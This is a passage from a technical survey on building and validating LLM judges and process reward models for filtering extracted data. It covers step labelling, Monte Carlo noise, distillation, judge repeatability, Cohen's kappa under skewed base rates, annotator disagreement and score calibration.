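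This may not hold for extraction, because choosing the answer people prefer is a different task from finding a mistake. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model look for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. It scored 63.8 when it wrote an analysis and 47.5 when it gave only labels. Checking a triple against its source is more like finding a mistake, so an analysis is probably worth having, even if it makes the token probabilities less informative.

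### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model needs thousands of labelled steps. People can label them, as they did for the solutions to mathematics problems in PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a larger model grade each step.

The other automatic method is Monte Carlo estimation, mentioned earlier, which has four steps:

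1. Take the problem and the solution up to the step in question.
2. Have a model, called the completer, finish the solution several times, often eight.
3. Compare each final answer with the known correct answer.
4. Turn the count of correct endings into a label.

If three of eight completions are correct, the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 if none is, so here it is 1.

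This takes a lot of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. A program can reduce the computation by searching for the first wrong step. It tests a step near the middle, then looks later if the completer still succeeds from there, or earlier if it doesn't. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) noticed that the first mistake tends to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones. They adjusted the search's starting point and the number of completions to the difficulty, which cut computation by 64% compared with checking the steps in order.

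Monte Carlo estimation requires a known final answer. Mathematics datasets provide one, but most texts awaiting extraction don't. A developer could use hand-labelled passages, such as the 5,000 in the Chinese histories project. The generator would finish the extraction eight times from a given translation, and a program would count how often it reached the annotators' triples. That count would measure how likely the generator is to reach those triples from the translation, not whether the translation is correct.

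### The Qwen team's comparison

The current view of these labels comes from the Qwen team's January 2025 paper. The team first trained judges on Monte Carlo labels, but when these judges picked the best of eight solutions, none beat a majority vote among the eight answers. This result led the team to run the three-way comparison, in which every judge was a 7B model (seven billion adjustable parameters).

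The main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Unlike the F1 for extracted triples, its F1 combines the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepts. This F1 is low if either share is low. Besides the averages given earlier, the table shows both shares for olympiad problems, one of the four groups in the test.

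| Source of labels | Training samples | First error found (olympiad) | Flawless solutions accepted (olympiad) | Average F1, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Larger judge, same data | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The human labels covered only one of the four groups, yet the judge trained on them had a large advantage on harder problems from other sources. On grade-school problems, however, Monte Carlo labels gave the best result, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels.

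The two shares correspond to different filtering mistakes. The judge trained on the larger model's labels accepted almost every flawless olympiad solution but found the first error in only a quarter of the flawed ones. A filter built on it would rarely discard valid work but would let many mistakes through. The judge trained on Monte Carlo labels did poorly on both kinds of solution.

The team then kept only the samples where the Monte Carlo estimate and the larger judge put the first error in the same place. This consensus filtering left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A judge trained on these samples did about as well as one trained on the larger judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

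Hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones after filtering. The two had performed about equally before, apparently because noise hid the difference. A correct step on a difficult problem may get a soft label well below 1, which makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect step.

With a larger consensus set of about 1.5 million samples, the team's final 7B judge reached 73.5. The 72B model that had supplied the verdicts scored 61.2 when prompted to do the same test, presumably because the Monte Carlo estimates had removed many of its mistakes from the 7B judge's training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that automatically generated step labels can be worse than LLM or human ones, and that consensus filtering can make them more reliable.

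### Removing the noise from Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labels reward wrong steps that the completer later corrects and penalise correct steps when the completer later fails for unrelated reasons. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* shows a judge that had learned both mistakes. The judge gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

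Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels from four models with human labels. When a label placed the first error too early, the model completing the solution was usually weak on that problem. The stronger Qwen model's late labels were usually on problems that were easy for it, because it could recover from mistakes.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled correct from very few successes behave like mislabelled ones and harm training. But the Qwen team's judges got worse as the team required more successes out of eight to count a step as correct. These results are compatible because requiring more successes catches lucky recoveries but also marks many correct steps on hard problems as wrong. Leaving out the doubtful steps may be safer than changing their labels.

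Sun and colleagues allow for difficulty by dividing the completer's success rate after a step by its rate from the problem alone. If the rate falls from 80% to 20%, the ratio is 0.25 and the step probably did damage. If it rises from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 2 and the step probably helped. A simple count of successes after each step would score the two the same. They label a step correct when the ratio exceeds 0.5, a cutoff they chose after comparing the ratios with 1,000 human labels. Their judge, trained on 50,000 steps, picked right answers more often than one trained on PRM800K for two of three generators. But the Qwen team found that judges can do well on this kind of test even when they judge steps poorly.

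Ding and colleagues also adjust for difficulty by dividing each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem. They keep only problems with a high success rate, because their labels are less noisy. They use soft labels for the two steps before the apparent first error, since the real error is often slightly earlier, and hard labels for all other steps.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a small LLM to deal with self-correction. The LLM reads each successful completion, and if the completion repaired the step being scored, the success no longer counts in that step's favour. The researchers then train a judge, have it rescore its own training data, and replace any label that differs greatly from its score. They repeat this three times. This second stage relies on the judge being right more often than the labels it replaces, which is plausible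 only after the first stage has removed much of the noise.

These are the ProcessBench results for 7B judges. The training sets differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Labels | Training samples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling*) | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| The same, without self-corrections | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| The same, after repeated relabelling | 128,000 | 57.4 |
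| Monte Carlo from a 1.5B model, adjusted (Ding and colleagues) | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| The same, plus labels from two more models | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Consensus with a 72B judge (Qwen team) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

Corrected Monte Carlo labels can therefore match human labels on average F1 without a large judge. On olympiad problems, however, the best judge from Ding and colleagues accepted only 47.8% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3% for the judge trained on human labels. As a filter, it would discard about half of the flawless solutions to these problems.

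Some of the noise can remain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a step judge only on whether each whole solution is right. The researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". Performance tended to fall as the share of flawed solutions rose, but the researchers still describe their method as robust to this noise.

### Training without step labels

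More recent work needs far fewer labels. Fan and colleagues train a judge that writes an analysis, labels each step and then says whether the whole solution is correct. They reward the judge only when that final verdict is right. A judge that checks the steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so rewarding the verdict should also reinforce the checking.

A 4B model trained this way on 3,200 solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than any other trained judge in the study, and higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3) when they were prompted as graders. The older o1-mini, also only prompted, scored 87.9. The improvement depended on the written analysis. For a related 4B model, a version that gave only labels gained 0.7 points over the first stage of training, while the version that also wrote an analysis gained 13.9. So the Qwen team's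 ranking of label sources applies to judges that output only a number, and a judge that writes out its checks may not need step labels.

This is attractive for extraction because annotators could mark whole records as right or wrong without marking each step. But the method depends on wrong steps leading to wrong results. When Fan and colleagues tried it on models that carry out tasks with tools, the gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. They attribute the small gains to failures caused by a missing action rather than a visibly wrong one. Extraction has the same problem when a step omits something, and when a bad translation is still followed by true triples.

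A judge may also learn a shortcut. One of the weaker models became better at judging whole solutions while its step labels got worse. A developer who wants to use the step labels therefore still needs some human-labelled steps to test them.

### Copying a large judge into a small one

A large model may grade well but cost too much to run on every step. Distillation reduces the cost by training a small model to reproduce the large one's verdicts. Starling, the biomedical system, uses a distilled judge, and the scorer in the Chinese histories project seems to have been trained in a similar way.

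He and colleagues trained StepRM, a 7B model that reads text and images, on 200,000 steps that o4-mini had graded, although their introduction gives the figure as 50,000. Half of the steps had scores above 5 and half had 5 or less, so StepRM couldn't do well by giving every step a high score. It receives the same kind of input as o4-mini, including the task, the recent actions and an annotated screenshot. It outputs a score without the written analysis that o4-mini gives, which makes it cheaper to run but leaves users with no stated reason for a rejection.

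To compare the two judges, they filtered a separate pool of 200,000 steps with each, then trained new models, called students, on the higher-scoring steps. The table shows how often, in three tests, the students completed tasks on live websites at the first attempt.

| Student | Test | No step filter | o4-mini filter | StepRM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | WebVoyager | 27.0% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
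| 7B | Mind2Web-Live | 6.3% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| 7B | Online-Mind2Web | 9.5% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| 32B | WebVoyager | 33.4% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| 32B | Mind2Web-Live | 8.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 32B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.1% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

The 32B students averaged 27.5% with o4-mini as the filter and 27.0% with StepRM. The 7B students averaged 24.7% with o4-mini and 20.5% with StepRM, compared with 14.3% without a step filter. StepRM gave about 95% of o4-mini's improvement for the 32B students but only about 60% for the 7B students. He and colleagues describe StepRM as on par with o4-mini, which fits the 32B results better than the 7B ones. It isn't clear why the gap between the filters was larger for the 7B students.

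Student models' success is also an indirect measure of a judge, because two filters can disagree about many individual steps and still produce equally useful training sets. In extraction, the kept records are often the final product, so a team that distils a judge should compare the small judge's verdicts with the large judge's, record by record. The team should also compare them with human labels, because StepRM learned to imitate o4-mini, including its mistakes, and o4-mini agreed with people on only 73 of 100 steps.

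## Repeatability and agreement with human annotators

The figure of 73 steps in 100 measures o4-mini's validity, or whether its verdicts are right, using human verdicts as the standard. Repeatability is a separate property that means giving the same item the same score every time, so even a judge that passes every record is perfectly repeatable. Teams often test repeatability first because they only have to run the judge again, whereas testing validity requires people to read the sources.

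### Stable scores and right scores

Baysan, Uysal and İşlek (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured repeatability and agreement with a human annotator on a small extraction task from sahibinden.com, a Turkish classified advertising site. The task is to turn a search such as "2+1 apartment for rent in Sefaköy" into a record with a category, a district and a number of rooms. Two programs, one based on an LLM and one on rules, produced records for 66 searches, and an annotator scored them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored each record ten times. The table shows how much the scores varied between runs (their standard deviation) and the rank correlation between the average scores and the annotator's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

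| Judge and prompt | Source of the records | Variation between runs | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, basic prompt | LLM | 0.023 | 0.38 |
| Pro, basic prompt | LLM | 0.061 | 0.49 |
| Pro, with scored examples | Rules | 0.508 | 0.85 |
| Flash, with examples and the correct record | LLM | 0.024 | 0.90 |

Flash was equally stable in the first and last rows, but its scores followed the human scores far more closely when the prompt included the correct record. A filter can't use that setup, because if the correct records were available, there would be no need to filter. The third row has the least stable scores but the second-highest correlation with human scores, partly because the rule-based program tends to be either very right or very wrong, which makes its records easier to judge. Averaging ten runs also removed much of the noise, so a filter that runs the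 judge once would do worse.

Newer models show the same pattern. Qwen 3 8B, one of the two consistent but biased judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but its Cohen's kappa on a benchmark of answer pairs was only 0.289. It also chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes a proof that reliability and validity place no bound on each other, so a high score for one does not guarantee a high score for the other.

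Repeatability matters for a filter because an unstable judge may keep a borderline record in one run and discard it in the next. Baysan and colleagues ran the judge five times for pass/fail verdicts and took the majority. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### What happens when wording, format or order changes

A stricter kind of repeatability test changes the item in a way that shouldn't affect its score. *Judge Reliability Harness*, the testing library mentioned earlier, comes from the RAND Corporation. It makes altered copies of answers and counts how often a judge gives each copy the expected score. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, and on two sets of answers to harmful requests, which they mostly judged yes or no. These are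 the averages for the four judges:

| Change to the answer | Student essays | HarmBench (harmful content) | FORTRESS (security misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated runs | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only (range of three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer, same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

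The layout tests added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces or indented lines. The researchers conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing, except on FORTRESS, where paraphrasing did more. The evidence for this is weak. Each test used only about ten items, so one item can move a judge's result by ten points. The judges also did about as badly on unchanged essays as on altered ones, which suggests that they often disagreed with the expected score regardless of layout. Layout does seem to have had an effect on HarmBench.

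The last row matters most for filtering. For this test, a model rewrote each answer to deserve the opposite verdict, and on FORTRESS the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. If all the original answers were valid, a judge that passes everything would get a perfect score on the other tests but score zero on this one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* criticises earlier work on judge bias for testing only edits that should not change the verdict.

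Both kinds of test are easy to make for extraction. A program can take a record that people have confirmed, such as (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Qin), and reorder its JSON fields or change the indentation, which should not affect the verdict. Replacing Qin with Wei should change the verdict. One confirmed record yields many tests this way, although a swapped name may be easier to notice than a generator's real mistakes.

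Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, used an even simpler test, in which a judge compares two identical answers and should declare a tie. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. Two Qwen judges, each tested with a neutral and a strict prompt, showed no such preference on any of 102 tasks. But when one answer was better, the older judge chose it 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and 59% with the strict one, counting ties as misses. The newer judge's rate fell from 87% to 79%.

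In a larger test of 485 tasks, another judge met the researchers' overall standard under both prompts. But it chose the right answer in only 58 of the 154 tasks about following precise instructions when given the strict prompt. An extraction team could miss a similar weakness if it pooled its results for dates, names and relations.

When a judge compares records, their order can affect its choice as much as their content. Usami and colleagues gave 60 pairs of equally good answers to Llama 3.1 8B in both orders, and it chose the same position both times for 58 of the pairs. When Baysan and colleagues stopped varying the order and always put the same program's record first, their judge's kappa with human choices fell from 0.81 to 0.64. A filter that scores one record at a time avoids this problem.

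Blank inputs need a separate test. The same Llama model correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical texts, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Extracted records often have empty fields, so blank inputs may be common.

Norman and colleagues recommend running the judge at least three times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They also recommend turning off caching, because stored replies will make any judge look stable. If the runs agree almost perfectly, they advise checking for position bias before calling the judge reliable. Usami and colleagues add that changing the rubric, the prompt template or even the software that runs the model produces a different judge, so the old test results may no longer apply.

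### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For pass/fail verdicts, chance agreement is the probability that both raters pass an item plus the probability that both fail it, if each gave out verdicts at random at their usual rates:

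chance agreement = (judge's pass rate × person's pass rate) + (judge's fail rate × person's fail rate)

In the invented table from the first section, people would pass 80 of the 100 records, the judge passes 78, and the two agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20, or 0.668. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. A judge that passed everything would have observed and chance agreement of 0.80, so its kappa would be zero.

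Nearly equal percent agreement can come with very different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. With a basic prompt, Flash agreed with the annotator on 74% of the pass/fail verdicts for the LLM's records (kappa 0.28) and on 77% of the choices between the two programs' records (kappa 0.64). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 64% for the first task and 38% for the second, where a tie was a third possible answer.

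Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate. The next table uses the same invented judge, which accepts 90% of valid records and 30% of wrong ones. Only the share of valid records changes.

| Base rate | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 86% | 67% | 0.58 |
| 95% | 89% | 83% | 0.34 |
| 98% | 90% | 87% | 0.18 |

As the base rate of valid records rises, percent agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the judge remains equally good at telling valid records from wrong ones. At a base rate of 98%, a sample of 100 records contains two wrong ones, so most of the disagreements are valid records that the judge rejected.

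A low kappa on nearly perfect data therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad, but it does mean that high percent agreement is poor evidence that the judge is good. Publishing separate accept rates for valid and wrong items is more informative, provided the sample has enough wrong items to make the second rate meaningful.

### Starling's human check

Starling, the system that extracts biomedical facts from papers, shows how much the base rate can matter. Its generator, Gemma 4 31B, produces records that the judge then passes or fails on five criteria:

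| Criterion | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Task relevance | The record contains the kind of fact the task calls for |
| Label correctness | The main value matches the text |
| Support fidelity | The supporting passage is faithful to the paper |
| Entity attribution | The claim really concerns the named molecule, gene or protein |
| Accuracy | The core claim doesn't contradict the source |

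In the body of their paper, Jones and colleagues describe the last criterion as covering secondary fields, such as whether patients had eaten before taking a drug, but the full rubric limits it to the core claim. It therefore isn't clear how closely the filter checks the secondary fields, which are one of the main advantages they claim over older databases.

The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a small model distilled from GPT-5.4. For each of six tasks, GPT-5.4 graded 5,000 records. The researchers trained the small model to imitate the grades on 3,000 of them and trained it on 1,000 more with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct output. They set aside the last 1,000 for testing but don't report the result, so readers can't tell how often the judge agrees with GPT-5.4 on new records.

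Six annotators checked records from two of the tasks: whether a drug crosses the blood-brain barrier, and LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. For each task, all six reviewed the same 20 records and each reviewed 5 more alone, for a total of 50. The first three rows below are the published results, and the last three are calculated from them.

| | Blood-brain barrier | LD50 |
|---|---|---|
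| Human pass rate | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Judge-human agreement | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Human-human agreement | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| Chance agreement (calculated) | 94.7% | 88.7% |
| Judge-human kappa (calculated) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Human-human kappa (calculated) | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The calculation assumes that all raters, including the judge, pass the same share of items and that chance verdicts are independent. For the blood-brain barrier task, chance agreement is then 0.973² + 0.027², or 94.7%, and the judge-human kappa is (0.958 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947), or about 0.2. This also assumes that the 97.3% pass rate for all 50 records holds for the 20 shared ones. The result is sensitive to that rate, and a pass rate of 96% on the shared records would give a kappa of about 0.45.

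Jones and colleagues conclude that their judge is as consistent with the annotators as the annotators are with each other. The figures support this, but they are weak evidence that the judge can find wrong records. If the overall pass rates hold for the shared records, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time on the first task and 94.0% on the second, in both cases more often than the real judge did. The low human-human kappas suggest that the annotators seldom failed the same items, so there was little agreement about errors for the judge to match. The paper also doesn't specify whether the annotators were compared with the distilled judge or a larger model.

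The published percentages probably count verdicts on single criteria, not on whole records. Six annotators and 20 shared records give 120 record-level comparisons with the judge, and no whole number of agreements out of 120 gives 92.0%. With five criteria there are 600 comparisons, and 552 of 600 is exactly 92.0%. If the pass rates also count criteria, the share of records that passed all five is lower, and could be as low as 87% for the blood-brain barrier and 70% for LD50 if every failure fell on a different record.

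Jones and colleagues describe the human pass rates as matching those of two frontier judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but the judges' rates, unlike the human ones, count whole records. Each judge reviewed at least 3,000 kept records per task, and the table shows how many it failed on at least one criterion.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-brain barrier | 4.05% | 5.88% |
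| Gene-disease links | 0.88% | 5.70% |
| LD50 | 3.89% | 5.72% |
| Oral bioavailability | 0.56% | 5.06% |
| Protein location | 1.12% | 5.56% |
| Chemical reactions | 4.68% | 7.78% |

For oral bioavailability, the share of a swallowed drug that reaches the bloodstream, GPT-5.4 failed nine times as many records as Opus. In a dataset of about 164,000 records, that is the difference between roughly 900 errors and 8,300. The error range in the paper's introduction, 0.6–4.7% per task, is for Opus alone. Because GPT-5.4 was the distilled judge's teacher, its results also suggest that the small judge keeps 5–8 records in every hundred that its teacher would have failed.

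All of these checks on the frontier judges' error rates used records that passed the filter. Jones and colleagues report no audit of rejected records, so we don't know how many valid facts the judge rejected.

They did carry out a larger human check of the finished data, comparing it with older databases compiled by hand. They looked at molecules for which Starling had at least three records, and investigated those where most of the records contradicted the database. For one blood-brain barrier database, there were 138 such molecules. The database was wrong about 98 of them, Starling was wrong about 10, and the literature was ambiguous on the other 30. For example, the database wrongly listed levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, as unable to enter the brain.

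This is better evidence for Starling's accuracy than the agreement figures. But it applies to the majority result from several records, which can be right even when some of those records are wrong. The annotators also didn't check molecules on which Starling and the database agreed, so they would have missed any errors the two share.

### Agreement differs by step

A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between steps. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trained a step judge for models that answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching documents. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team, labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad. As a check on the labels, Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps under the same rules, and 499 of the results were usable.

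| Type of step | Steps | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 81% | 0.61 |

Kim and colleagues describe the overall kappa as substantial, using a common scale from 1977 on which "substantial" starts at 0.61. But for reasoning steps, the two models agreed little more than they would by chance. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful new information, which the rules require for a good label. They also point out that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit and make up even less of the training data.

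The labelling prompt includes the correct final answer, which probably helped both models agree on the answer steps, but an extraction judge isn't given the correct answer. Reasoning steps are rare in the *PRO-Step* data, whereas every record in the Chinese histories project has their closest equivalent, a semantic links step, which counts for a fifth of the total score. A team that scores steps should therefore calculate kappa for each one.

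The researchers also labelled the steps in 50 attempts and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them, but they don't report kappa. If they passed steps at the same rate as QwQ-32B did in the full dataset (64%), chance agreement would be 54% and kappa about 0.65. By this estimate, 84% agreement in *PRO-Step* is stronger evidence than 95.8% agreement in Starling, because the *PRO-Step* data contains many more bad steps.

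*LLM-as-Judge Meets LLM-as-Optimizer* is a closer parallel to step-by-step extraction. It describes a judge for records of chemistry lab procedures, which list actions in order instead of filling a fixed set of fields. Chemists annotated more than 800 reaction steps by hand, and a second LLM revised the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to the chemists'. The abstract reports "good agreement" with the experts but gives no figure, so the result can't be compared with the kappas above.

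Revising a prompt to match human labels can make agreement look better than it will be on new data. Baysan and colleagues improved their prompts on the 66 searches until Flash agreed with the annotator on 94% of pass/fail verdicts, with a kappa of 0.86. They then tried the prompts on 600 of the site's most common searches, which were shorter and vaguer. Agreement was 93% for vehicles, 66% for real estate and 40% for vehicle parts.

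After another round of revision, agreement on vehicle parts rose to 94%. This figure is probably too favourable as well. The researchers had adapted the prompts to this larger set, and its human labels were an LLM judge's drafts that people had corrected. People who start from a model's verdict are more likely to agree with it. A sounder method is to have people label the records without seeing the judge's verdicts, and to keep some of those records out of all prompt revision.

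### When annotators disagree with each other

All of these measures treat human verdicts as correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that researchers measure judges against fixed sets of labels without auditing the labels. The errors in the blood-brain barrier database show that this can be a serious problem.

Annotators disagree for several reasons. Some disagreements come from carelessness, which a second reading will fix. Others come from unclear instructions. For example, one annotator may pass (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Qin) because envoys normally belong to the state that sends them, while another may fail it because the sentence doesn't state this. The project then has to decide whether such inferences count, write the decision into the rubric for both the annotators and the judge, and relabel the affected records.

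In other cases the source supports more than one answer, so some disagreement with a judge is not an error, as Usami and colleagues note. Jones and colleagues therefore used an "ambiguous" category when they compared Starling with the older databases. For one LD50 database, annotators put 48 of the 95 disputed molecules in this category. Their verdicts on those molecules would have been close to arbitrary if they had been forced to choose a side.

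Many projects settle disagreements by discussion and keep only the final label. Baysan and colleagues had one annotator label the records and revise the labels after feedback from five domain experts. This produces a cleaner standard but does not measure how often the experts would have disagreed if they had worked alone, so it is hard to know how high a judge's kappa could reasonably be. It is better to collect independent labels first, calculate human-human agreement, and only then discuss the differences.

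The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, makes direct use of the disagreement. It tests whether a judge could replace one of the annotators:

1. At least three annotators and the judge rate the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one annotator and, for each item, compares how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining people.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
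4. A statistical test shows whether the judge's share is high enough. It may be slightly lower than the annotator's, since the judge is cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator. The judge passes the test if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose annotators A and B pass the Qin triple, annotator C fails it, and the judge passes it. With C left out, the judge matches both A and B while C matches neither, so the judge does better. With A left out, the judge and A each match B but not C, so they tie.

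The test's advantage is that nobody has to decide who was right about the triple, but it doesn't solve the base rate problem. If nearly all the records are valid and annotators rarely fail the same one, a judge that passes everything will almost always agree with the majority. It could outscore every annotator without finding a single error. Like kappa, the test needs a sample with plenty of wrong records.

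### Why a second judge can't replace people

Human labels are expensive, so some teams compare their judge with another model instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for models that delegate work to other models. A judge based on GLM-5.2 reviewed 4,413 generated examples and kept 2,871. To validate the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 examples, and the two models gave the same overall verdict on 91.

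The sample came from all the generated examples, including those the filter would reject, so it is more informative than a sample of kept examples. If GPT-6 Sol passes examples at about the same rate as GLM-5.2, the kappa is about 0.80. The researchers correctly describe the comparison as a measure of how much the choice of judge matters. They also take it as support for the filter, although no person checked any verdicts in this comparison.

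Two judges can agree perfectly and still accept wrong records. Suppose they review 100 records, 20 of which are wrong. Both accept the 80 valid records and the same 12 wrong ones, and both reject the other 8. They agree on every record, so their kappa is 1, but 12 of the 92 records they keep are wrong. Real judges can come close to this if they have learned similar habits from similar training data.

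Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on a record that is clearly right or wrong, one of them has made a mistake. GPT-5.4 failed 5.06% of Starling's oral bioavailability records and Opus failed 0.56%. If they judged the same records, they disagreed on at least 4.5% of them, so their error rates add up to at least 4.5%. A person would have to read the papers to find out how many of the mistakes each judge made.

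A second judge helps people decide which records to read first. Reading the disputed records will show which judge is more often right, but people also need to read a random sample of the records the judges agree on, because any errors the judges share will be there.

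## What it means for a judge's score to be calibrated

The random sample that people read to check a judge's verdicts can also show whether its scores are calibrated. Written formally, a calibrated judge meets this condition:

P(record is valid | score = s) = s, for every score s

For a step score, a team also has to know which event the probability refers to. A score of 0.4 for the mistranslation of the Zhang Yi sentence could be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of eventual success, even though the translation is certainly wrong. A score can also be miscalibrated for the event it is meant to predict. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of eventual success.

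### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

In this invented example, a judge gave one of four scores to each of 100 records, and people then checked them all.

| Judge's score | Records | Valid | Share valid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.10 |

The judge is overconfident at the top of the scale, where its scores exceed the share of valid records. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of records:

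ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.18

Judges give many different scores, so researchers group them into bins, often ten of width 0.1, and compare each bin's average score with the fraction of its records that are valid. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a valid record and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. For a record scored 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the record is valid and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The average over all 100 records is 0.251.

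The two measures can disagree. Compare this judge with one that gives every record 0.6, the base rate, and with a corrected version of the first judge that replaces each score with the share of valid records at that score:

| Judge | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.18 | 0.251 |
| 0.6 for every record | 0 | 0.240 |
| Corrected scores | 0 | 0.218 |

The constant judge has a perfect ECE but is useless as a filter because it can't separate valid records from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning. The Brier score distinguishes the constant judge from the corrected one because it rewards both calibration and separation. But it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that it ranks the original judge below the constant one, even though only the original judge, of the two, can sort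 the records.

### Changing the scale without changing the order

The correction in that example changed 0.95 to 0.75, 0.80 to 0.60, 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.20 to 0.30, but the records stayed in the same order. Any strictly increasing change of scale preserves the order, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that it also leaves a standard measure of ranking unchanged. A judge can therefore rank records well even if its scores are badly calibrated.

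The effect of the correction depends on the filter. A filter that keeps the top 40% of records keeps the same 40 before and after the correction. A filter that keeps every record scoring above 0.9 keeps 40 before the correction and none after it, because no group of records in the example was 90% valid.

### Why a reward of zero has no fixed meaning

Preference-trained reward models have a further problem, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves their loss unchanged. The constant can even differ from one source sentence to the next, because both records in a training pair come from the same sentence. If c is the constant for that sentence, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is:

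−log σ((chosen reward + c) − (rejected reward + c)) = −log σ(chosen reward − rejected reward)

In the earlier example, two records of the Zhang Yi sentence had rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, but rewards of −1.0 and −2.5 would give the same loss. A filter that keeps every reward above zero, as at least one published pipeline does, would keep both records in the first case and neither in the second.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, applying the σ function to a single reward gives the probability that the record is better than an imaginary record with a reward of zero, not the probability that it is valid. For example, a reward of 2.0 gives σ(2.0) = 0.88, but the training data doesn't show how good the imaginary record is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied σ to the rewards from a model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The resulting "probability" was 0.90 on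 a set of answers, 47% of which were correct.

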